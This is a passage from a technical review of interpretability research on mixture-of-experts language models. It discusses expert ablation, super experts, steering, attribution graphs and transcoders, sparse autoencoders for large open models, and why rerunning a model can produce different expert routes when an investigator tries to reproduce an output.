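| The top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

They conclude that sparse routing spreads knowledge over many parts, while the dense model concentrates it in a few. Before accepting this, we need to know how much of each model they masked. The counts below are calculated from the sizes they list.

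| | OLMoE-1B-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layers | 16 | 32 |
| Training tokens | 5.0 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Active parameters | 1.3 billion | 7 billion |
| Attention heads | 256 | 1,024 |
| Ten heads as a share of all heads | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Feed-forward neurons | 1,048,576 | 352,256 |
| Neurons in the top 1% | 10,486 | 3,523 |
| Neurons used for one token | 131,072 | 352,256 |

Ten heads are four times as large a share of OLMoE's heads as of OLMo's, which makes OLMoE's result more impressive. The neurons are harder to compare because masking a neuron has no effect on tokens that don't use its expert. If the masked neurons were spread evenly over the experts, about 1,300 of them would be in the experts used for any one token. That is 1% of the neurons in use, the same share as in OLMo. If all the masked neurons were in experts that ran, the share would be 8%. Unless the masked neurons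 were in rarely used experts, OLMoE lost at least as large a share of the neurons in use as OLMo did.

The amount of masking therefore doesn't explain the gap, but other differences could. OLMoE was trained on twice as much text as OLMo, with more code and maths, and Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data could be a confound. Longer training on its own is a less likely cause, because the damage from masking heads shrank as OLMoE's training went on but showed no clear trend in OLMo. OLMoE also has half as many layers and uses less than a fifth as many parameters per token.

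The result for attention heads is the hardest to attribute to routing, because attention is dense in both models. Routing could affect the heads only indirectly, by changing what they learn during training or how the rest of the model responds when they are removed.

OLMoE could also look more robust than OLMo if Gated-LPI were worse at finding the important heads and neurons in OLMoE. Masking the ones it picked would then do less harm, even if both models were equally fragile. Masking random heads and neurons would have given a baseline, but Wang, Li and colleagues don't report doing this. MoE models can depend on particular neurons. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by a different score, removed the top ones for a given domain, and concluded that the model relies on them.

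OLMoE withstands this masking better than OLMo, but we don't yet know whether routing is the reason. A better test would apply the same masking to a dense and an MoE model trained on the same data. Other groups have built small pairs like this to compare readability.

### Blocking the experts linked to a fact

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, had used an earlier version of the score on finished models. For each of 12 relations, they found the 100 most important neurons and ranked the routed experts by how many of these neurons they contained. They then blocked the top experts and let the router pick substitutes, so the routing was live. Their measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a prompt 1 point if the correct answer is the model's first choice, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. Averaged over the 12 relations, their results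 are:

| Model | Routed experts in total | None blocked | Top expert blocked | Top ten blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Blocking one expert hardly mattered in any of the models. Blocking ten cost OLMoE about a quarter of its score, but some relations suffered more than others. On capital cities, Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 0.71 to 0.40 and OLMoE from 1.0 to 0.76. (The abstract gives OLMoE's loss as 76%, apparently by mistaking the remaining score for the drop.)

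Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's robustness to its depth and its shared expert. Yet Mixtral, which has no shared expert, lost even less performance when ten experts were removed, although ten is a much larger share of its total. Li and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of a dense model, which would make it easier for one expert to substitute for another.

They also propose that shared experts do general work, such as recognising that Canada is a country, while routed experts supply the specific answer. When only Qwen's shared expert ran, the correct answer was in the top ten for 3% of prompts. When only the best routed expert ran, the correct answer was never in the top ten. With both, the figure was 82%, close to the normal 85%. These results show that the model needs both kinds of expert, but they don't show what either kind does. Qwen's shared expert is as wide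 as four routed experts, so switching it off removes half the active expert neurons in every layer, which never happened in training. Their neuron counts also fit the proposal poorly. The shared expert's most important neurons for capitals and for languages typically overlapped by less than 5%, which looks more like specific knowledge than general processing.

In another of their tests, suppressing one head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE lowered the average gate weight of the top four experts by 54% and the reciprocal rank by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run brought the reciprocal rank back to 85% of its original value, recovering about half of the loss. Removing a head from an MoE model can therefore do damage by disrupting the choice of experts, and an explanation that mentions only the head would leave this out.

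### When a removal does no harm

Suppose "Ottawa" has a logit of 10, the runner-up has 6, and one expert supplied 3 of the 10. Without that expert, "Ottawa" would have 7 and still rank first, so neither recall nor reciprocal rank would change. If the router then picked a substitute that also favoured "Ottawa", or a later layer compensated for the loss, even the logit might barely change, although the first expert helped produce the answer in the original run.

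Robustness can make an output harder to explain. Removal is the most direct causal test available, but in a model with many backups it will show no effect for parts that contributed to the output. Testing combinations would help, but DeepSeek-V3 uses 464 routed experts for a single token, and these form more than 107,000 pairs. In a fragile model, removing one part is more likely to change the answer, though the change may only reflect general damage to the model.

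Averages can also hide the outputs for which an expert was essential. For example, Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in the last layer of OLMoE without replacing them. The loss rose by 0.43 on average, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by 35%. But the median rise was below 0.02, and for one token in 20 it was 2.6 or more, which cuts the probability by a factor of at least about 14. For most tokens, the remaining expert and the rest of the model predicted almost as well as before. Someone explaining a particular output would have to test whether it depended on the removed experts.

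Choosing the expert and the prompt carefully also makes effects easier to find. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports one such case in MoE models with an unusual type of router. Zeroing the weights of a single expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The router could still select the zeroed expert, so no other expert replaced it in that layer.

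*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tested whether such effects are specific to one piece of knowledge. Deactivating the experts linked to a question broke the answer significantly more often than deactivating those linked to another question, which did only slightly more damage than deactivating randomly chosen experts. So the selected experts held something specific to the question. But many answers survived, especially for questions the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages tested, possibly because the model stores those facts in several places.

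### Experts that a model cannot do without

A few experts have no effective backup. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found ten such experts among the roughly 15,000 in DeepSeek-R1. With these ten skipped whenever the router selected them, R1's average score on five tests of maths, science and coding fell from 75.6 to 1.8. Skipping ten randomly chosen experts left it at 75.5.

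| Model | Super experts | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 | 69.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 |

The reasoning models were given different tests from the others, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But Qwen3 appears in both groups, and it lost far more in reasoning mode. Without its super experts, it repeated itself on nearly every maths problem until it reached the length limit. Small errors may build up more in a long answer than in a multiple-choice one. R1's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so testing next-token prediction alone would have greatly understated the damage.

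Su and colleagues trace the collapse to attention. The super experts are in the early layers and respond strongly to the first token of a text, whatever it is. They write extremely large values into that token's residual stream, and later attention heads then direct much of their attention to it. Such a token, called an attention sink, often carries little meaning, but the heads need it to keep the rest of their attention weights in a normal range. After the researchers removed Qwen3's three super experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90% in most layers. No other experts replaced the removed ones, but the researchers don't describe freezing the routes, so later routers could send tokens to different experts in response.

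Super experts show that a component can be essential to a model without explaining why it gave a particular answer. R1 needs its super experts to answer "Ottawa", but it needs them just as much to answer "Paris" or to write a sorting function. They also act mainly at the first position, so the token that produces the answer may not be routed through them. An account of why the answer was "Ottawa" can therefore treat them as background, although a mechanistic account of the whole model has to include them.

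The random comparison shows that R1 can lose a tiny fraction of the routed experts a token uses, but not that most of its experts are dispensable. A typical expert in R1 runs for one token in 32, so skipping ten random experts removes an average of only 0.3 of the 464 that a token uses.

Tests on a sample of layers can easily miss super experts. Engmann and colleagues examined only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose two super experts are in layers 3 and 4.

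Dense models have attention sinks too, so they also have parts that every output depends on. This could affect the comparison between OLMoE and OLMo. If the 3,523 neurons masked in OLMo included some that create its sinks, part of the 96% loss would come from a general breakdown rather than from losing stored facts. Wang, Li and colleagues could check this by testing whether the masked model still writes normal text.

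### Strengthening and silencing experts

Other researchers keep the experts and change how much they are used. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that tend to run at the marker that opens the model's reasoning, but not at the closing marker or at the word "Alternatively". They picked two, in layers 29 and 39. They left the router running and multiplied these experts' gate weights by 64 whenever it selected them.

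On a 2024 maths competition, R1 solved 25 of 30 problems instead of 22, but the researchers had chosen the number of experts and the multiplier using those same problems. On the 2025 competition, which they hadn't used for tuning, it solved 22 instead of 19, and it did equally well with a prompt asking for better reasoning. With only 30 problems, a difference of three could easily be chance, though seeing it in both competitions makes it somewhat more convincing.

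The intervention also raises gate weights far above their normal values. The average gate weight in R1 is 0.31, so multiplying it by 64 gives about 20, compared with a combined weight of about 2.2 for the other seven routed experts in the layer. Multiplying the weights of the top five experts by 64 instead of the top two reduced the 2024 result to 15 problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the top two "cognitive experts" but describe the idea as hypothetical, and the experiment doesn't show what either expert computes.

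In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) set out to stop models from rechecking answers they had already found. They had a language model label each step of many written solutions as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They then listed the experts that ran more often than usual during each kind of step. To silence an expert, they moved its router score below all the others in the layer, and to promote one, they moved its score above them. The router then selected experts as usual, so other experts ran in place of the silenced ones.

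Across four models and four tests, the best interventions shortened answers by a median of 30% and never lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Silencing or promoting the same number of random experts made answers longer in 14 of the 16 cases. However, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng chose the best interventions by comparing many expert sets on separate practice problems, and they did not select the random sets this way. The method is useful for saving computation, but the results are weaker evidence that the silenced experts do the planning or checking. The researchers write that such associations "do not by themselves establish what an expert causally controls". Other studies also report effects on safety behaviour.

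Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested more directly whether a route carries meaning. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they identified the expert that most often ranked first for a certain kind of token, such as the colon in a clock time. They then added a fixed bonus to these experts' router scores while the model processed a different kind of token, and let the router choose the other seven experts in each layer. When they promoted the clock-time experts at a colon in Python code, digits made up 79% of the characters that followed, compared with 9% normally and 2% when they promoted random experts.

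Topics were harder to change than formats. A route built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random route did, so the effect wasn't just repetition of the original words. But their probability was still below 1%, and the generated text stayed largely the same. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that formats persist because each digit makes another digit more likely. Applying the bonus to only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits.

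The bonus also gave the promoted experts much more influence than usual, with gate weights of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for an expert that ranks first naturally. When the researchers forced the religion experts to run with a nominal weight of one eighth, an equal share among eight experts, the effect on religious words disappeared. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion route had no positive effect even with the full bonus. The researchers suggest that no single expert in this model has enough influence over a topic, because its routed experts are small and its shared experts are always active.

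Finally, the researchers tested experts that Qwen3 had selected on its own. Removing one of the religion experts lowered the probability of religious words no more reliably than removing a comparable expert from the same layer. Amplifying an expert can therefore push the output towards a topic even if the model doesn't normally depend on that expert to write about it.

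## Tracing a computation through several layers

Removing parts one at a time can reveal which ones an output depends on, but not how they work together. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might work out "Texas" in one layer and use it to find "Austin" in a later one. Researchers show such a chain in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the parts active on one prompt, and each edge is labeled with how much one part directly contributed to another. Researchers have drawn these graphs for dense models from several families, but the results for MoE models are preliminary.

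### How to build an attribution graph

Graphs of individual neurons can become too large to read, so many researchers first replace each feed-forward layer with a transcoder. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed this in 2024. A transcoder is a second network that imitates the layer with a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

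A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses its feature activations to reconstruct the vector it reads, while a transcoder uses its own to predict a layer's output from its input. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own. One feature can therefore replace similar features in several layers, which makes the graph of the computation smaller. But a cross-layer transcoder can reach the right output by a shortcut, leaving out steps that the model takes.

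The next step is to freeze the remaining nonlinear parts at their values from the actual run, including the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation. Everything between two features is then linear, so the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is a simple product:

edge = z_s · (d_s · J · e_t)

The source has activation z_s and writes the vector d_s. The matrix J carries that vector through the frozen attention and normalisation, and e_t is the pattern that the target reads. The source adds z_s(e_tᵀ J d_s) to the target's input. If z_s is 2 and the part in brackets is 0.3, the source adds 0.6.

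A transcoder only approximates its layer's output, so the graph also has error nodes, which hold the difference between the layer's real output and the transcoder's. The software then prunes nodes that have little influence on the model's output. To calculate influence, it rescales the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1, multiplies them along every path to the output, and adds up the products. If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Austin", that path adds 0.3 to the influence of "Dallas".

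The graph is a hypothesis, because the frozen model only approximates the real one. To test it, researchers change features in the real model, for example with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. If "Texas" is a real step in the computation, replacing its features with those for "California" should change the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

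### Keeping the original neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built graphs without a transcoder, using the neurons of the dense model Llama 3.1 8B as nodes. They therefore also had to make each neuron's activation function, x · sigmoid(x), linear, which they did by freezing the sigmoid at its computed value. For x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88, so the frozen function is 0.88x and still gives the correct output of 1.76. Multiplying x by the ordinary gradient would give 2.18, which overstates the output.

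They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". After selecting the highest-scoring neurons, they set all the others to their average values in the original model and measured:

faithfulness = (m_selected − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, measured with only the selected neurons intact, with none intact, or in the full model. About 200 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1, and replacing the activations of those 200 with their averages removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many nodes when they used a layer's output coordinates instead of its neurons. This fits Mankash and colleagues' finding that output coordinates are no more readable than random directions. Subject-verb agreement is a simple task,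 though, and other behaviour may need many more neurons.

Neurons also do well in a direct comparison with transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders for dense models and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons. The features that aren't copies might therefore reflect the transcoder's training more than the model.

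Transcoders still have advantages. They imitated the layer's output more accurately than the strongest neurons alone, and they found concepts that no single neuron represents, such as particular two-word phrases. Some also leave less of a graph unexplained at a practical size. The usual measure is the replacement score, the share of influence that reaches the output through features rather than error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. For single-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the median score fell from 0.62 on the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.49 on the one with 27 billion, so even in a dense model of that size, about half the influence passes through error nodes.

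### What an MoE layer changes

A transcoder for an MoE layer has to reproduce the router's behavior as well as the experts', including the jumps in the layer's output when the router switches experts. Many transcoders have features that switch on abruptly at a threshold, so they can produce jumps. But replacing an expert in DeepSeek-V3 switches 2,048 neurons off and another 2,048 on at once, at a point that depends on the scores of other experts. To match this, the transcoder would need many features that switch at the same point.

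The transcoder would also get little training data for most experts. Draye and colleagues trained theirs for the small Llama model on 300 million tokens, all of which passed through every feed-forward layer. Of that many tokens, an average routed expert in DeepSeek-V3 would process only 9.4 million, and a rarely used one would process far fewer.

Layer size is another obstacle. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, while a typical transcoder for a model of that size has 262,144 features, just under two per neuron. A perfect transcoder could copy almost the whole layer by using one feature for each neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on layer 26, and it copied only 25.6% of the neurons. Starting the features at the neurons' own directions raised this to 44.0%. With the ordinary random start, the transcoder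 tended to copy neurons that fired often, which suggests that rarely used experts would be covered worst. Dense layers have a milder version of the problem. A network with the same design and width as one dense Gemma 3 layer learned to copy 72.6% of that layer's neurons.

The researchers advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which they say practically rules out transcoders for MoE models. In DeepSeek-V3, four features per neuron would mean 2.1 million features in each MoE layer. Each feature needs two vectors of 7,168 numbers, so the transcoders for all 58 layers would have about 1.75 trillion parameters, 2.6 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 itself.

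Using the original neurons avoids all three problems, because the graph contains the actual experts. But the software still has to freeze the route, so the graph can't show why the router selected one expert over another. It might show that a neuron in expert 17 promoted "Austin" without showing that expert 17 ran only because an earlier layer had written "Texas". Frozen attention weights leave a similar gap in dense models.

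Researchers could partly close the routing gap by treating close selections as outputs in their own right. Suppose expert B ran and expert C narrowly missed. With the normalisation frozen, B's lead before the sigmoid or softmax is a sum over all earlier components, and each component's term is:

lead(component) = output · (e_B − e_C)

If B led C by 0.15 and one attention head contributed 0.20 to that lead, B would have lost to C without the head's direct contribution. For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation would also have to account for the model's biases and its groups of experts.

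Xu and colleagues' method for predicting the effects of replacing experts already follows such links from layer to layer. When they used it to pick the five most influential of 32 combined replacements, it found 79% of them on Qwen and 83% on Gemma, compared with 63% and 78% for gradients and second derivatives alone. But the links connect whole experts, so they don't show which concept caused a switch.

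In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) change the architecture instead. Each layer writes to a small extra vector that only the routers can read, so a later router's preference for one expert over another can be divided exactly among the earlier writes. More than 90% of the total contribution came from writes other than the most recent one, so recording only the latest layer would miss most of it. But routers also read the ordinary residual stream, which the record doesn't cover, and Javat and Kazakov say the record isn't a complete causal explanation of routing.

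### Neuron graphs for three MoE models

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built neuron graphs for MoE models, in an appendix they call preliminary. They began with two Qwen models, one that runs 10 of 512 experts per layer and one that runs 8 of 256, and inspected a few graphs by hand. The shared expert's neurons were important but mostly polysemantic. In many layers, one routed expert dominated the rest, and its neurons seemed to have similar themes.

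They then measured this concentration in a third model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each of its 30 layers has a shared expert and 128 routed experts, eight of which run per token. They built graphs for 23 short prompts covering code, non-English text, facts, sequences and arithmetic, and added up the influence of each expert's neurons. The Gini index, which is 0 if all experts have equal influence and close to 1 if one has nearly all of it, averaged 0.92 within a layer. Some inequality is inevitable because experts that never run have no influence, but when the researchers divided each neuron's influence equally among the eight experts active on its token, the index was only 0.62. The top two routed experts in a layer generally had more than half of its routed experts' total influence.

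The routed experts together rarely had more than half of a layer's influence, and the shared expert had the rest. Someone reading a graph who concentrated on one or two routed experts per layer would therefore usually miss at least half of the layer's influence. In the last five layers, 25 to 29, pruning removed every routed-expert neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give two possible reasons: there may be a problem with how attribution graphs are formulated, or the routed experts may be less important in some layers. The first could come from the half-rule, which their method uses to divide credit between two multiplied numbers. If the software applies this rule to gate weights, a neuron in a routed expert loses half its credit to the gate weight, while a neuron in a shared expert without a gate weight loses none. Pruning neurons one at a time could also remove an expert whose many small contributions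 add up to a large one, which would make influence look more concentrated than it is.

It is also plausible that routed experts matter less in some layers. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE's last layer, most predictions barely changed. A similar test on Gemma 4, removing all the routed experts in layers 25 to 29 while keeping the other routes frozen, would help decide between the two reasons. If the output changed substantially, the graphs would be missing something important.

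Some evidence suggests that neurons are a better basis for graphs in MoE models than in dense ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that represented 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether each neuron's strongest example contained the phrase. Almost none did in dense models, but 20.1% did in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, probably because it has so many more neurons. Transcoder features for dense models still did much better, at 75.6%.

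### Dividing a feature among experts

A feature dictionary can also show which experts produce a concept. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million features each on the outputs of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, so the activation of any active feature splits exactly into one term per expert:

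z = Σ gᵢ (w · Eᵢ(x)) + b

Here w is the pattern the feature reads, and b is a constant. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, although the largest gate weight averaged only 23%. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since the largest of eight varying numbers always exceeds their average. The stronger evidence is that the same experts tended to contribute most across many texts. For 62% of the features in layer 30, exactly one expert supplied at least a fifth of the total contribution on average.

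A language model then described up to 2,000 of the features that each expert led. For one expert, 86.7% of them concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% of features drawn from the other experts. This result and Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts serve many unrelated topics can both be true, because Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router select an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues studied what the expert mainly contributes once it runs. The Java expert could run on plenty of other text and add little there. The percentages also count every feature equally, however rarely it is active, so they don't measure how much of the expert's work involves Java. Some experts had mixed roles, including one whose label combines coding algorithms with musculoskeletal fitness.

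Someone reading a graph could use this method to find which expert to examine for a given feature. But it covers only one layer at a time and doesn't trace where the expert's input came from.

### Feature dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi and gpt-oss

Researchers have mostly trained SAEs on one or a few layers of the largest open MoE models. Nobody appears to have published a transcoder or an attribution graph for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss or any Kimi model.

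Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presented two SAEs for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, one trained on general reasoning and one on maths. According to the release's name, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the SAEs read layer 37 of the model's 61. Goodfire found features for behaviour such as backtracking. It strengthened a "division" feature while R1 answered "What is 1024 times 2?", aiming to make the model divide instead of multiply. Strengthening an "answer quickly" feature shortened R1's reasoning.

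Steering unexpectedly failed at the start of R1's reasoning and worked only after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". For some features, stronger steering also unexpectedly returned R1 to its original behaviour before making its text incoherent. Goodfire suspects that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects for it, but hasn't tested this systematically. The results show that these features can affect the output, but not how R1 computes the features or which experts are involved.

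Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The SAE reads the residual stream of one layer, just after the feed-forward block has added its output. The compressed activations from that layer for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes. Goodfire used the SAE's features to steer the model's reasoning as the model generated it. Neither this post nor the R1 release gives the accuracy with which the SAEs reconstruct the activations, so we can't tell how much of either model's activity they miss.

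The *gpt-oss-20b* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features, hosts residual-stream SAEs by Andy Arditi for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. Each SAE has about 131,000 features, with automatic labels, and the set includes SAEs after layers 7, 11 and 15. Lasy and colleagues used SAE features from the same model to predict routing.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release by Alibaba's Qwen team, contains SAEs for every layer of five dense and two MoE models, all trained with the same procedure, which allows a closer comparison between MoE and dense models. In one example, a Qwen3 model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers found a highly active feature for Chinese, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. The dense Qwen3-1.7B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B have residual streams of the same width, and the release includes SAEs for both with 32,000 features,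 50 of them active per token. It would be useful to compare how well these two sets reconstruct activations and how readable their features are, though the models also differ in size and depth.

Research on smaller dense models has gone further in explaining how a behaviour arises. In Llama 3.1 8B, earlier research traced addition mainly to 28 neurons in layer 18, and switching them off reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features in three transcoders that matched these neurons. In the dense Gemma 3 27B, they used a neuron graph to look for the source of distressed replies to impossible puzzles. Reversing and amplifying the output of 41 neurons reduced the share of conversations rated as distressed from 66% to 31%, without affecting scores on two standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

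The closest dense counterpart to R1 is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders that learn only how this training changed the feed-forward layers. The researchers used attribution graphs to trace the model's expressions of hesitation to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened the model's answers, often without reducing their accuracy. R1 may produce hesitation differently, because the smaller model learned to imitate R1's text, not its internal computation.

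## Reproducing and examining an output of a large open model

Most of the methods described so far need a running model, so an investigator who starts with an old output, as often happens, has to run the model again to explain it. The output might be an answer that a user complained about last week. Tiny numerical differences between the two runs change a dense model's activations slightly. In an MoE model, they can also change which experts run, so the second run may use parameters that the first did not.

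### How rounding can change a route

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes expert B's router score as 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 − 9.00. Working from left to right, it rounds 10.04 down to 10.0 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, rounds 10.08 up to 10.1 and ends with 1.10. If expert C scores 1.05 and the router can select only one more expert, it selects C in the first case and B in the second. Real software keeps more digits, so rounding can only change the order of scores that are much closer together.

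The order of additions depends on how the software divides up the work. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this order varies on a public server. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets the same result every time. But a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software uses different routines for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

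To measure the effect, the company gave the MoE model Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This shows that batch size caused the variation, but the company didn't record which experts the model used or run the test on a dense model, so it's unclear how much of the variation came from routing.

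### How often the experts differ

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the routes directly in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates a model's answers and another computes the probabilities of the same tokens to update the weights. The researchers had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, a serving program, and then fed the same text through Megatron, a training program.

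The weights and tokens were the same, but about 10% of the routers selected different experts. The selection differed in at least one layer for 94% of tokens, and in about six of the model's 48 layers for the average token. The text of an answer is therefore not enough to recover which experts processed it.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to the generated tokens. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical.

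| Model | KL divergence between the two programs |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE), each program selecting its own experts | 0.00154 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Megatron using the experts SGLang selected | 0.00075 |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 0.00064 |

Routing replay, which forces Megatron to use the experts SGLang selected, removed almost 90% of the gap between the MoE model and the dense one. It also cut the number of tokens whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two to about a tenth. The comparison between the models is loose because they differ in size and design. But replay changes only the selection of experts within one model, so its effect is good evidence that most of the MoE model's extra disagreement came from routing.

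Developers use replay because these mismatches can make training collapse. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek has preserved and replayed routes in its reinforcement learning since its V3-0324 model. Its training software can therefore record the routes an investigator would need, but the company may not keep them for the answers it serves to users.

People who run a large MoE model on a small computer face a similar problem, because they often keep some experts on the GPU and the rest on the CPU, and the two chips add and round differently. In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced differences the size of rounding errors into the outputs of 87 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This changed 15.8% of routing decisions, mostly where two experts were almost tied. Computing the router's scores at higher precision reduced the figure only to 13.5%.

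The model then solved 160 maths problems at temperature 0 with different numbers of experts on the GPU. Moving experts to the GPU changed at least 159 of the 160 texts and 8.8–10.0% of the final answers. When the GPU reproduced the CPU's arithmetic exactly, all 160 texts stayed the same.

A model with more experts may have more near-ties. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models with 8 to 64 experts per layer, keeping total and active size fixed and always running a quarter of the experts. Xin counted a decision as a near-tie if the scores of the last selected expert and the first unselected one differed by less than 1% of the spread of the token's scores. Near-ties made up 2.7% of decisions with eight experts and 23% with 64. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer, but it is thousands of times larger than these models and selects a smaller share of its experts, so we can't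 confidently extend the trend to it. Nobody appears to have published how often routes change in V3.

### Dense models vary too

Dense models don't always reproduce their outputs exactly either. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, switched three dense models between two attention routines that perform the same calculation in different ways. The text changed for 39–55% of maths prompts. Repeated runs of one model with the same routine produced different text for less than 1% of prompts.

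Verma also sent one prompt to several models in batches of different sizes and repeated the test five times. The dense Qwen3-8B always gave the same answer, while the dense Qwen3-14B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B each gave two different answers. The MoE model gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8 different answers. The models weren't matched, and Verma didn't log which experts the MoE models used, so this is only weak evidence that routing makes the text less stable. The replay evidence is stronger, but it concerns token probabilities rather than the text.

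A change in wording often doesn't change the result. Many servers save time by storing their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reusing them in later requests. When Verma turned this feature on, 34–47% of the answers to maths questions changed in wording, depending on the model, but only 1–2% went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. A different route through the experts still matters to someone explaining a particular answer, even if the answer is the same, because they may name experts that didn't run the first time.

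### Token dropping

Some MoE software limits how many tokens each expert can process in a batch. The limit is usually:

capacity = c · T · k / N

Here T is the number of tokens in the batch, c is a safety margin, and each token uses k of the N experts. With 4,096 tokens, eight of 256 experts per token and c = 1.25, an even share would be 128 tokens per expert and the limit would be 160. If the router sent 200 tokens to one expert, the software would drop 40 of them. Those tokens would skip that expert but still receive the output of the other parts of the layer.

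Dropping tokens makes a routing log unreliable if the log lists the experts the router selected rather than those that ran. One user's text can also determine whether another user's token reaches an expert. In one of Xin's training runs, the software dropped 1.2% of tokens when it applied the limit to the whole batch, and 1.8% when each of eight processes applied its own limit.

DeepSeek reports that V3 dropped no tokens in training and drops none when it serves users. In DeepSeek's own system, every expert selected for a token therefore processed it. Another company hosting the same weights could still limit how many tokens each expert processes, so an investigator should ask the host whether it does.

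### What DeepSeek-V4's kernels guarantee

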